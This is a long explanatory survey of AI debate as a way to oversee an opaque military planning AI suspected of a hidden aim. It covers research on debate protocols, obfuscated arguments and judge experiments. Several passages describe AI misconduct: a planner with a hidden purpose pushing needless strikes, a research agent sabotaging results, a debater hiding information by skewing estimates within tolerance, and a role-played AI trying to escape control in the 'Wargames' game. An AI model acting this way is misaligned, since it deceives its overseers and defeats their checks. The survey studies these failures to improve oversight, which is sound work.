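Whether the second AI builds a rival plan or critiques the first AI's plan, the debate needs much the same inputs. Both systems need the same intelligence, since otherwise they may disagree only because one has seen a photograph of a flooded road and the other hasn't. They need the same written statement of the commander's aim, including how much delay is acceptable to save a life, since otherwise each may be right about a different question. Both need access to the simulator so that each can rerun the other's simulated battles. A rival planner also needs enough time and information to build a whole plan, while a critic can start from the existing one.

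Irving and colleagues add that the debaters must be about equally strong, because a much stronger one might tell lies that the other can't refute. They therefore use two copies of the same system. But copies are likely to share a mistaken belief or a wrong aim, so a commander worried about a hidden purpose would rather have a separately built rival, although nobody can then be sure the two are well matched.

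A rival plan gives the commander something to do if the first plan fails. Comparing the two also shows what the first plan gives up, which can reveal excess losses. But a verdict that one plan is better doesn't show that it is good. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported tests on coding and reasoning problems in which the debaters could choose their own answers. Debate did worse in 11 of 16 conditions than consultancy, in which a single AI argues for its answer. When both debaters were wrong, judges tended to endorse whatever sounded plausible. A commander choosing between two bad plans could make the same mistake.

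A critic judges one plan and points out where it fails, but offers no alternative if the commander rejects it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this format on programming problems and visual puzzles, with a critic free to agree or disagree. The format beat consultancy in three of five pairings of models. Almost all of the gain came from the critic's opening statement, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable. A staff with little time may therefore be able to skip the rebuttals, at least on problems with a definite right answer.

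A critic that must always object will invent objections to sound plans, and the staff will learn to ignore it. But if the critic is allowed to agree and both systems can win that way, the contest is no longer zero-sum. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for honesty but decided against it, because the two could then tell lies that were consistent with each other. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the critics mostly erred by approving wrong answers rather than by inventing objections. So an objection that the staff can check should probably count for more than a critic's approval.

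Thunderforge, a prototype that Scale AI is building for the Pentagon, is the closest thing to an AI critic in actual military planning. An IEEE Spectrum article quoted in beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames* describes several AI agents that critique war plans in different domains and flag weaknesses that human planners have missed. The article also gives an example of how a language model can go wrong when it writes the plan, a convincing scheme that sends a warship through Australia, which a critic could easily refute with a map. As described, Thunderforge helps planners improve a draft but does not have its agents argue against each other before a judge.

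### Training with debate and judging with it

Irving and colleagues intended debate mainly as a way to train AI systems. The systems debate many questions. People judge some of the debates, and a model trained to predict their verdicts judges the rest. After training, the system can give its opening answer without a debate, because training has discouraged answers that would lose. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a shorter account for general readers, cautions that there is no guarantee the debaters will end up making correct statements.

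*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) separates two uses of debate: training a model so that honesty is its best policy, and catching a false answer when the model gives it. A staff with an opaque plan is more likely to want the second, as a single debate about that plan before the commander decides. Usual practice does neither. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that oversight often consists of one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer, which is the structure of consultancy.

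The zero-sum reward works through training. Telling a planner that it will "win" if the judge prefers its plan does nothing unless earlier training has taught it to argue for that reward. A planner trained to maximize enemy losses, but never to debate, will argue in whatever way that training happened to produce. A single debate can still help, because facts such as the arrival time of a bridging column don't depend on the planners' incentives, but those incentives can't be expected to keep the planners honest.

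Debate training, on the other hand, might remove a hidden purpose rather than just catch one of its results. Over thousands of exercises, a planner that ordered needless strikes would keep losing debates to rivals that could show how many soldiers those strikes would lose, and training would gradually change it. There is less evidence for this than for debate as a check. *debate with self play best of n optimization* notes that public experiments have mostly tested whether debate helps a judge reach better verdicts, and that there has been little work on using it as a reward.

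### A safety case, for low stakes only

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, outlines one for a system trained by debate. Its example is an AI research agent that might sabotage its company's research, for instance by producing false results.

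The argument has four steps. First, training has made the agent good at debate. Second, an agent that is good at debate gives wrong answers in only a small share of cases. Third, continued training keeps that share small while the agent is in use. Fourth, the setting can tolerate that error rate.

Buhl and colleagues' first two steps depend on several assumptions that nobody can yet guarantee. The agent must not have avoided winning arguments during training, because training could not then reinforce them. A rival planner that could expose needless strikes, but never did so in exercises, would fail this condition. The debate rules must defeat obfuscated arguments. The human judges may make random mistakes, which average out, but not systematic ones, such as a shared belief that waiting is always the cautious choice. For the protocol Buhl and colleagues had in mind, the conclusion must also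 survive small changes in the probabilities behind it. They say that nobody can make a strong argument from the sketch with present techniques.

The fourth step is the hardest to apply to war. Buhl and colleagues call a setting low-stakes if ρ × k is small compared with everything at stake, where ρ is the largest loss a single decision can cause and k is how long the system runs before it is retrained, counted here in decisions. Suppose an AI system routes supply trucks, each decision can lose at most one truck, and the system is retrained after every 50 decisions. The army can then lose at most 50 trucks before retraining, which it can survive if it has thousands. At the river, ρ × k is large even though k is one, because a single decision can lose a large part of the division. More frequent retraining can't help, because the first error may cause that loss.

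A low error rate is also little comfort when the errors may not be random. If a planner gives bad advice in 1 percent of cases, those could be the cases where bad advice does the most harm. Buhl and colleagues allow for this by assuming that every error has the worst possible result. They argue that their research agent still couldn't do much damage, because it works in an isolated data center that its operators reset after each run of perhaps 12 hours. They also exclude questions that involve value judgments, whereas planning a river crossing requires deciding from the start how to weigh the mission against the soldiers' lives.

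Army exercises are low-stakes in this sense, and so is much routine planning. But a planner that has done well in exercises may behave differently in a war. The third step then fails, because there is no chance to retrain the planner between its first bad plan and the consequences. For high stakes, Buhl and colleagues suggest having the system propose many possible actions and debating those before anyone carries one out. They think this might fix the third step but would only partly fix the fourth. A military staff could at least do this, since its plans exist on paper before anyone acts on them.

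### Where war makes debate harder

The theory of debate covers games between opponents, so it can in principle handle an enemy who reacts. One planner can defend the plan while the other chooses the enemy's replies. But war lacks the fixed rules and fully visible board of Go, and a plan's predicted result depends on how hard someone has looked for the enemy's best reply. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (Vidra and colleagues, 2026) scored simple computer-generated plans in 50 invented scenarios. The plans won 92 percent of the time against a single enemy response and 82 percent when the enemy took the best of eight. The scenarios and combat formulas were too crude for these percentages to mean much outside the test, but one would expect plans to win less often when the enemy has more responses to choose from. A planner that claims its plan will succeed should have to say how many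 enemy responses it tried, and its rival should be free to add another.

The judge can't check some facts. Irving and colleagues say that debaters can't usefully argue over whether a coin came up heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. The enemy reserve's orders pose the same problem, as does a report from a secret source if the staff officer judging the debate isn't cleared to see it. The honest answer may then be that nobody knows when the reserve will move, and Irving and colleagues would have the judge reward a debater who shows this. The debater has to show it because a planner that could win just by claiming uncertainty would do so every time. When the deciding fact can't be checked, the commander can ask which plan does less badly if the guess is wrong.

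Time is also short. Two AI systems can exchange arguments in seconds, but a reconnaissance flight takes hours, and the judge needs time to think. Irving and colleagues cite two studies in which time pressure affected people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they already believed its conclusion, and one that found no such effect. At the river, delay also favors the first planner, which proposed waiting, because each day the staff spends on the debate is a day of waiting. A fair procedure would set a deadline and specify beforehand what the division will do if the debate hasn't finished.

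Finally, the staff suspects a hidden purpose. Whether the planner has enemy losses as a goal is a poor question for a debate, because no photograph or radio call can settle it. The staff has to replace it with a claim about the plan that the planners can argue over, such as "the strikes after the fourth day do not reduce the division's expected losses". The debate doesn't establish how far the answer supports the suspicion, so someone has to judge that afterwards.

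A debater may be able to serve a hidden purpose even when the debate reaches the right verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, studied a version in which one debater estimates a series of probabilities and the other can challenge any estimate that is off by more than a set tolerance. They showed mathematically that a debater can shift each estimate slightly, within that tolerance, to convey information unrelated to the question and still win. The amount of information conveyed this way can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

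A planner at the river might similarly overstate the reserve's speed, strength and readiness by 2 percent each. Each error would be too small to be worth contesting, and the planner might even be right about the nine days, but the commander would think enemy reserves are more dangerous than they are and might approve more strikes at the next river. Holland and colleagues propose checking for estimates that are repeatedly skewed in the same direction over many rounds. This adds work for the judge, and they claim only that it limits the particular strategy they studied.

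## Arguments too complex to refute, and debate rules that limit them

The debate at the river worked because the rival planner knew which sub-claim to attack, and one radio call then settled the matter.

Suppose the planner had instead defended the nine days with twelve sub-claims, supported each of those with twelve more, and each of those with another twelve. That makes 1,728 statements at the lowest level, one of which is false, and a single false statement is enough to make the argument fail. The rival has good reason to believe that waiting will lead to more deaths, because the division does worse when it waits in nearly all of the rival's simulations, but it can't tell which statement is false. If it disputes one at random, the staff will almost certainly find that statement true and side with the planner.

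This is an obfuscated argument, and the planner may have made it unintentionally, since it may not know where the false step is either. Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020, after a series of debates between people over physics questions. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) note that such arguments appeared unplanned in experiments of this kind, and take this as a sign that debaters in some settings are likely to make them without intending to.

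They give an example from arithmetic. Alice claims that a very large number is prime. Bob runs a quick test, which shows that the number has factors but doesn't reveal them. Alice then divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that each one contains no factor. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false, but Bob can't say which without finding a factor, and this is so hard that widely used encryption has long relied on the difficulty. When Alice miscounted the primes below a million, by contrast, Bob could always work out which half of her count was wrong.

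Bob might still win by explaining his test to the judge, but the rival at the river has no such short proof, only another large set of simulations. The staff also can't take the rival's word that there is a mistake somewhere, because a rival could say that about any long argument, including a true one. A few checks won't let the staff distinguish the planner's argument from a true one, because 1,727 of its 1,728 statements are true.

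Some knowledge has no steps to check. An officer who has seen many crossings may look at a map and feel that one will go badly, without being able to say why. A planner trained on a million simulated battles may have learned a pattern in the same way, and it would have to construct any chain of reasons for the judge afterwards. If the rival's doubts about the nine days are of this kind, it could lose the debate even if it is right.

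The rival's best course is probably to argue from a record, for example that waiting led to greater troop losses in 140 of 200 similar exercises. The staff can look up each exercise, and a few errors wouldn't change the majority. The record supports the rival's conclusion without explaining it, and only if the exercises resemble the present case.

### Writing out the whole argument

One remedy is to explain every sub-claim. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduced doubly-efficient debate, in which the first debater writes out its complete argument, down to steps that a person could judge one at a time. The second debater points to a step it thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The second debater doesn't need any insight into where the mistake might be, because it can test each of the 1,728 statements.

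Debate is called doubly efficient when both the honest debater and the judge do only a limited amount of work. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proved that an honest debater can win with not much more computation than the argument requires, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments needed doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that if an argument is a calculation made of simple yes-or-no steps, the judge needs to read at most log₂(number of steps) + 3 bits. The logarithm covers the location of the step that the critic disputes, and the other three bits are the step's result and its two inputs. For a calculation of about a million steps, this is 23 bits. The result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, which can always find the false step. The difficulty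 with obfuscated arguments is therefore that the critic may be unable to find the false step, rather than that the judge has too much to read.

People don't always agree, so the 2023 paper also has a version in which the first debater gives a probability for each step. In one example, an AI system reviews studies of caffeine and learning, and leaves one out because it estimates a 75 percent chance that a person would call it flawed. If the critic objects, a group of people read the study, and the AI system wins if close to three quarters of them call it flawed.

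This version works well only if small errors in the judgments don't add up to a large error in the conclusion. If each judgment in a 1,000-step argument shifts by a tenth of a percentage point, a certain yes could, in the worst case, become a no about 63 percent of the time. The proof therefore uses a constant, K, which limits how much the conclusion can change when the judgments change. The number of judgments needed depends on K instead of the argument's length, but even with K = 1, the proof's formula calls for about 20 million opinions on the disputed step, so any practical version would need a weaker guarantee. The judge also has to tolerate a small error at each step, and Holland and colleagues showed that a debater could use this tolerance for a hidden purpose.

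An AI planner could easily write out 1,728 statements and a rival could easily read them, so writing out the whole argument is probably the best remedy at that size. But with twelve levels of sub-claims instead of three, the argument would have about 9 trillion statements. The planner must also be able to put its reasons into steps that careful people could check, a requirement that Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras name as a key limitation. A truly opaque plan might be too large to write out and might also rest on reasons that the planner can't put into such steps.

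### Estimating instead of accusing

Prover-estimator debate, the 2025 proposal, does not require the whole argument in writing. At the river, the planner would be the prover and its rival the estimator. A round goes as follows:

1. The planner splits its claim into sub-claims.
2. The rival states how probable it thinks each combination of true and false sub-claims is. It doesn't have to pick one to attack.
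3. The planner picks a sub-claim for the next round and says whether the rival has rated it too high or too low.

Each round also checks whether the rival is consistent, by comparing the probability it gave a claim earlier with the one its new estimates imply. The last round instead compares the rival's probability with a person's judgment. The planner gains only if it correctly identified whether the rival's probability was too high or too low.

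Suppose the rival is sure that exactly one of the planner's twelve sub-claims is false, but has no idea which. It can give each sub-claim an 11 in 12 chance of being true. To gain much, the planner would have to pick the false one, where the rival's figure is badly off, but the planner doesn't know which it is either. On any of the others the rival is off by only 1/12, and if the planner obfuscates again at the next two levels, the error shrinks to 1/144 and then 1/1,728. The planner therefore gains almost nothing from a flawed argument unless it can find the false step, which the older rules required the critic to do.

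Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest planner can win against any estimator if it knows the answers to its own sub-claims and its argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the sub-claims have only a small effect on the conclusion. They also proved that for any dishonest planner there is an estimator that keeps its gains low, whether or not the argument is stable. When an argument is unstable, therefore, the protocol errs on the side of rejecting it, even if it is true. (The first version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which three of the present authors found and corrected.)

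The guarantee against dishonest planners has several weaknesses for a commander. It holds on average over many questions, but the commander has one plan. The right estimator depends on the planner it is used against, so training has to keep readjusting it. The computation it needs includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of sub-claims at each level. This factor is 512 for three sub-claims and about 69 billion for twelve. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but nobody can run the procedure it uses, because that requires the right answers in advance. Training would have to find the estimator some other way.

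The first published attempt to train language models with prover-estimator debate failed. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to debate questions about long reading passages. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent without a clear upward trend, and its prover hardly changed its behavior. Sub-claims often had little to do with the claims they were meant to support. Guan and Hou believe the cause was a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and how language models learn, and not just the models' size. That explanation is hard to establish with models that struggled to write a coherent sub-claim. Guan and Hou don't regard the result as a refutation of the protocol, and they didn't test obfuscated arguments directly.

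### Objecting that a claim is too sensitive

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, from October 2026, drops the estimates. The planner splits its claim into sub-claims and says which are true. The critic may then object that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the sub-claims, and if the sensitivity exceeds a limit set beforehand, the planner loses at once. Otherwise the critic picks a sub-claim, and the two repeat the process on it. A person judges the last sub-claim directly.

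*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* measures sensitivity by a quantity called fractional block sensitivity. A "sensitive block" is any set of sub-claims such that reversing the planner's answers to all of them would overturn the conclusion. The critic gives each sub-claim a weight, t, of zero or more, so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The sensitivity, S, is the smallest total that makes this possible:

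S = minimum of (t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ)

The critic then picks each sub-claim with a probability of t/S. If the planner's conclusion is false, the sub-claims it answered wrongly form a sensitive block, because correcting them overturns the conclusion. Their weights therefore add up to at least 1, so the critic picks one of them with a probability of at least 1/S.

If a plan needs all twelve conditions, each condition is a sensitive block by itself and must have a weight of 1. The sensitivity is 12, and a random pick finds the lie with a chance of at least 1 in 12. Now suppose the division needs any two of three crossing sites, and the planner says that all three are usable. The conclusion that the division can cross is false only if at least two sites are unusable, so a weight of ½ for each site is enough. The sensitivity is 1.5, and the chance of finding the lie is at least 2 in 3.

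The weights can differ. If the plan needs the bridging column and two of the three sites, the column gets a weight of 1 and each site ½, for a total of 2.5. The critic asks about the column 40 percent of the time and about each site 20 percent. It then has a 40 percent chance of catching the planner, whether the planner has lied about the column or about two of the sites. If the critic picked evenly among the four, it would have only a 25 percent chance of catching a lie about the column.

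If the planner claims that m interchangeable conditions hold and the plan needs any k of them, the sensitivity is m / (m − k + 1). The sensitivities multiply across levels of sub-claims.

| What the plan needs | Sensitivity | Least chance of finding a lie | Least chance over three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 of 12 conditions | 12 | 1 in 12 | 1 in 1,728 |
| Any 11 of 12 | 6 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 216 |
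| Any 9 of 12 | 3 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 27 |
| Any 2 of 3 crossing sites | 1.5 | 2 in 3 | 1 in 3.4 |

The staff can run the debate many times. If the judge makes no mistakes, an honest planner with a good enough argument should win every time, so a single loss exposes a lie. For a 95 percent chance of catching a lie over three levels, the staff would need nine debates for the crossing sites and about 5,200 for the twelve conditions. For the twelve conditions, it would be better to check all 1,728 statements once. Debate reduces checking the most when many pieces of evidence are interchangeable. For example, if a claim depends on the majority of 99 reports and the planner says that two thirds support it, the sensitivity is about 4. Three levels of such claims would contain nearly a million statements, yet one debate would have about a 1 in 64 chance of finding a lie.

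All these figures apply to a critic that knows how the argument fits together but can't tell which sub-claims are true. A critic that recognizes the false step can challenge it directly, as the rival did with the bridging column, so one debate is enough even if the sensitivity is 12.

The new rules also fix two of the weaknesses of prover-estimator debate. The guarantee holds for each claim instead of on average, and honesty is the best strategy for either side whatever the other does.

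### Which war plans would pass

If the staff sets the limit at 4, a plan with twelve necessary conditions loses as soon as the critic objects, even if all twelve hold. Rejecting such plans will often do little harm, because they are fragile. If each condition independently has a 95 percent chance of holding, all twelve will hold only 54 percent of the time. With the same chance for each of three crossing sites, at least two will be usable more than 99 percent of the time.

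Plans with fallbacks are therefore easier to check, as long as one fallback can replace any of several things. If a division needs two sites and has only two, the sensitivity is 2. A third site lowers it to 1.5, and a fourth to 1.33. Giving each of the twelve conditions its own backup would make the plan safer but leave the sensitivity at 12, because the plan would still need twelve different jobs done and the lie could be about any of them.

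The rule can also lead the staff to reject the best plan available. Crossing tonight may depend on the bridging column, the flooded road, the weather and several other conditions, all of which must hold. The planner that wants to wait might claim that all 40 of its strikes will succeed and that any 25 would be enough, which gives a sensitivity of only 2.5. With a limit of 4, the staff would reject the crossing and go on debating the strikes, even though its suspicions were about the strikes. An argument with low sensitivity is easy to check, but a planner with the wrong aim can make such arguments too.

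An honest planner whose argument is too sensitive can look for another argument for the same plan, since it needs only one that passes. For example, it might report that 8,700 of 10,000 simulated crossings succeeded. If the staff requires at least half to succeed, the sensitivity is about 2.4. But this argument also depends on the simulator modeling the road correctly, since an error there could affect all 10,000 runs. Adding that condition raises the sensitivity to about 3.4, which is still under the limit. A planner that leaves out the condition makes its argument look less sensitive than it is, and the critic should object to the omission before calculating anything.

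When an argument is excessively sensitive, a staff would probably do best to demand more checks or a better argument. Rejecting the plan outright makes sense in training, where the planner can learn to make sturdier arguments, but the division at the river may have no sturdier option.

### How much better the rules could get

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also contains a proof that no cleverer rules could do much better without further assumptions. If an argument has d levels, each with a sensitivity of at least S, any procedure that gives the right answer with a probability of at least 1 − ε must make at least

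(1 − 2ε) × Sᵈ

checks. For 95 percent reliability over three levels, that means at least 1,556 checks for the plan with twelve conditions and 4 for the crossing sites. With fewer checks, there is always some false version of the argument that differs from the true one only in statements the checker is unlikely to look at.

The total includes the critic's checks as well as the judge's. Doubly-efficient debate can reduce the human share to a single check, but the critic must still make the rest. At the river, the rival could make most of the 1,556 checks itself if it could predict what a staff officer would conclude about each statement, but not if each check required a reconnaissance flight.

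The proof treats human judgment as a black box. The debaters and the judge can ask a person a question and get an answer, but they can't see how the person reached it. If the judgment came from a known computer program, older results in computer science would allow much stronger protocols, some with only one debater. According to the paper, it is implausible that those methods could work for people, because someone would essentially have to read the code behind a human judgment.

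Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, ask what a single planner could prove without a rival, because they doubt that debate can count on having two equally able AI systems, one of them truthful. They show that one planner is enough if a small share of wrong answers would not change the result, because the staff can then spot-check the answers. In their most efficient protocol for this case, the number of checks is inversely proportional to that share, so a result that tolerates 1 percent wrong answers takes about ten times as many checks as one that tolerates 10 percent. They suggest making judgments more reliable by asking several people and taking the majority answer, though this won't help if they all use the same out-of-date map.

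One check is enough if the answers come from a source with the algebraic structure of a low-degree polynomial. Chen and colleagues point out that any database can be put into this form. But their methods need an exact description of the calculation at the start, whereas a debate can work out its sub-claims as it goes. A planner might therefore be able to prove its fuel and bridging figures from the division's own records without a rival. The staff would still need someone to argue the other side on matters of judgment, such as whether the enemy commander will commit the reserve.

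## How well people and weaker AI models judge AI debates

Debate rules can narrow a dispute to one sub-claim, but a judge still has to decide whether that sub-claim is true. The proofs mostly assume the judge can do this. Since 2022, researchers have tested this assumption by having debaters argue before a person or a weaker AI model, usually about questions whose answers the researchers already knew.

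### Hidden evidence and visible evidence

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues ran the first of these experiments in 2022, with people in every role. Hearing one or two turns of argument did not make the judges significantly more accurate on hard reading-comprehension questions. In *Debate helps supervise unreliable experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues let the debaters read a text that the judge couldn't see. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy when skilled people did the arguing, but not when GPT-4 did.

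In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two strong language models argued over a question about a science-fiction story, and a judge who hadn't read the story picked an answer. Debate made weaker judges more accurate, and making the debaters more persuasive improved accuracy further. Human judges outperformed AI judges under every procedure tested. Later that year, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues) also tested tasks in which the judge could see everything the debaters saw. On those tasks, debate was little better than letting the judge answer alone, and it could reduce accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

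Debate probably helped judges more when they couldn't see the text because the debaters were supplying facts. A judge who hasn't read the story learns something from every accurate quotation, even if the argument around it is weak. Elasky and colleagues draw the same conclusion because debate's advantage shrinks once the judge can see the passage.

Judging an opaque plan is closer to the case where the judge can see everything. The staff at the river has the whole plan, and both planners work from the staff's own intelligence, so the difficulty is understanding the plan. The early successes are good evidence that a rival could point out a flooded road the staff had overlooked, but weaker evidence that it could help the staff assess thousands of simulated battles.

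### An experiment with 507 people

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports the largest recent test with human judges. The researchers chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, and wrote ten pairs of statements on each, with one true and one false statement in every pair. In one pair, the true statement was that American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic airliners, and the false one was that it only funded exploratory research. Someone who believes that supersonic airliners never flew will tend to choose the false statement.

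Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair of statements, each defending the one it was given. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words, and both wrote at the same time in each round so that neither had the last word. The judges were English speakers recruited online. About half started with the true general belief about their topic and half with the false one. In the basic debate condition, a judge chose a statement, read one debate and chose again. In consultancy, a single copy of the model argued for one statement, true or false, while the judge asked it questions.

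| How people decided | Correct at the start | Correct after debate or consultancy | Correct after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% | – |
| Debate, then discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Debate, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
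| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |

The gains were statistically significant only in the basic debate condition and in both kinds of voting. To get the voting results, Carro and colleagues took answers that people had already given on their own and calculated what small groups of those people would have decided by combining them.

The 16-point gain is encouraging but less decisive than it looks. The debate group started at 41 percent, below the 50 percent that guessing would give. If the debate had only made people doubt a false belief and guess instead, their accuracy would still have risen to 50 percent, so only the last 7 or 8 points need to come from recognizing the better argument. With roughly a hundred people in each condition, a difference of that size could easily be chance, and so could the 9-point gap between the final scores for debate and consultancy.

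A commander who starts with a false belief would still benefit from becoming less sure of it. In consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer, as in most military briefings. This was worse, because it left people more confident but no more accurate.

People who were more confident after a debate were more often right. Among those who judged individually or later discussed the question with others, 61 percent were right after the debate. Of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100, 74 percent were right. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy only to 75 percent, and 28 percent of the judgments met it. A staff could treat low confidence as a reason to seek more evidence, but one in four of the most confident judges was still wrong.

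In Carro and colleagues' experiment, discussion added almost nothing to what people had concluded alone. Officers who have heard two planners argue might therefore do better to write down a verdict and a confidence level before they discuss the debate. That would also keep a senior officer's view from becoming everyone's, although the experiment didn't test this because its participants were strangers without ranks.

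### AI models as judges

A staff short of time may want an AI model to judge the debate, or at least to screen it. Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 judgments from AI models, and the results varied by model. When the models were given no added beliefs, GPT-5.2's score rose from 84.8 to 90.4 percent after it read debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. The score of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72 to 48 percent.

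The stronger models probably knew many of the facts already, so debate had little to add. Carro and colleagues therefore told some judges to hold a true or false belief about the topic. Claude Sonnet 4 moved further toward whichever belief it was given, going from 91 to 93 percent correct with the true belief and from 13 to 8 percent with the false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better, rising from 4 to 20 percent with the false belief. These results are hard to interpret because the judges had instructions both to answer from the assigned point of view and to abandon it if the debate provided strong enough reasons. A judge that kept the false belief may simply have been following the first instruction.

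Panels of AI judges didn't reliably help either. Increasing a panel from three judges to seven made no significant difference. In panels made up of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, discussion pushed judges toward the majority view whether or not it was right, and forcing them to agree reduced accuracy from 49 to 44 percent. Discussion did improve accuracy, from 58 to 64 percent, in panels of seven judges drawn from different models. Those judges also had different invented personalities, so it's unclear which kind of variety mattered.

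*SLMJury* (2026) found much the same with small models judging whether answers were correct. The best of ten three-model juries was right 89.61 percent of the time and the best single model 89.55 percent, because the leading models made mostly the same mistakes. Juries that discussed their verdicts did worse than their strongest member alone. A commander who sees seven AI judges agree should first ask how many different models the judges run on.

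### When a critic improves the verdict

Elasky and colleagues' tests, in which one strong model played both proposer and critic before a weaker judge, offer an explanation for the mixed results. Debate beat consultancy in three of the five pairings. It did so only when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairings, the critic was about as good as the judge, so it couldn't help the judge much. The critic's advantage over the proposer didn't predict success, because the stronger model was better at checking solutions than at producing them in all five pairings.

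Elasky and colleagues measured the second part by reading the explanations judges gave for correct verdicts. In the three successful pairings, the judges had worked through the solution themselves in 91 to 100 percent of the debates reviewed. In one failed pairing, the judge did so in 67 to 82 percent of cases without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one, because it began summarizing the critic's objection instead of testing it. A staff officer would make the same mistake by noting in the minutes that the rival disputes the bridging column's arrival time, without radioing the column to check.

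*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, June 2026) added mathematics problems. Its scores average how well the judge handled right and wrong solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. A perfect score is 1.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Solution alone | Solution with its author's defense | Full debate with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
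| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.58 |

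Consultancy is a weak baseline in some of these comparisons. In mathematics, all three judges did worse after hearing the author defend its solution than after seeing the solution alone. For gpt-oss, debate clearly beat consultancy, but the judge did only as well as it would have with the solution alone. Compared with seeing the solution alone, debate gave a large improvement in three of the eight rows and a modest one in a fourth. A staff that wants to know whether a rival planner helps should therefore compare its verdicts after a debate both with those it reaches by studying the plan alone and with those it reaches after an ordinary briefing.

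A reader objected that this score might favor debate, because consultancy makes judges approve too often. The main gains remained when the researchers recalculated the results in other ways. Measured by plain accuracy, though, debate's five clear gains over consultancy were only 2.5 to 11 percentage points.

The follow-up also showed that judges relied heavily on the critic. The Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it identified correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of the drop must come from the difficulty of the questions, since those that defeat a strong critic are hard for everyone. But Elasky and colleagues think the judges often accepted the critic's opinion without checking the solution, even though their instructions told them to check it. If a commander's staff judges debates the same way, the commander who relies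 on their verdict is relying on the rival planner's opinion.

### How much stronger the debaters can be

These judges were usually only somewhat weaker than the debaters. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate what happens as the gap widens. They used Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the weaker player's expected chance of winning is

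1 / (1 + 10^(gap / 400))

With a gap of 400 points, the weaker side is expected to win 1 game in 11, or about 9 percent. But a model that is 400 points stronger in general may not be 400 points stronger at a particular job. Engels and colleagues therefore took each model's general rating from a public ranking, had many models play four games against one another, and fitted lines relating general ability to skill in each role.

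They then estimated how often a chain of overseers would succeed, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and checks a stronger one still. Every check has to succeed, so two checks that each succeed 70 percent of the time give only a 49 percent chance overall. With the best number of checks for each game and a total gap of 400 points, the estimated success rates are 51.7 percent for debate, 13.5 percent for the party game Mafia, 10.0 percent for finding hidden functions in code, and 9.4 percent for a game called Wargames.

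Wargames is set in a fictional company that is close to building a very capable AI, and despite its name it involves no armies. One model plays the AI, with instructions to win people's trust and escape from the company's control. Another plays a monitor that tries to stop it. In each of five simulated months, both submit five actions to a third model, the narrator, which writes an account of what happened. At the end, the narrator decides whether the AI escaped. "Success" means that it didn't, or, for a chain of overseers, that the monitor won at every link. The 9.4 percent therefore does not measure the chance of winning a battle or the chance that a staff would notice a bad plan. It also comes from role-play, and Engels and colleagues caution that a model able to write a clever escape story may not be able to carry out an escape.

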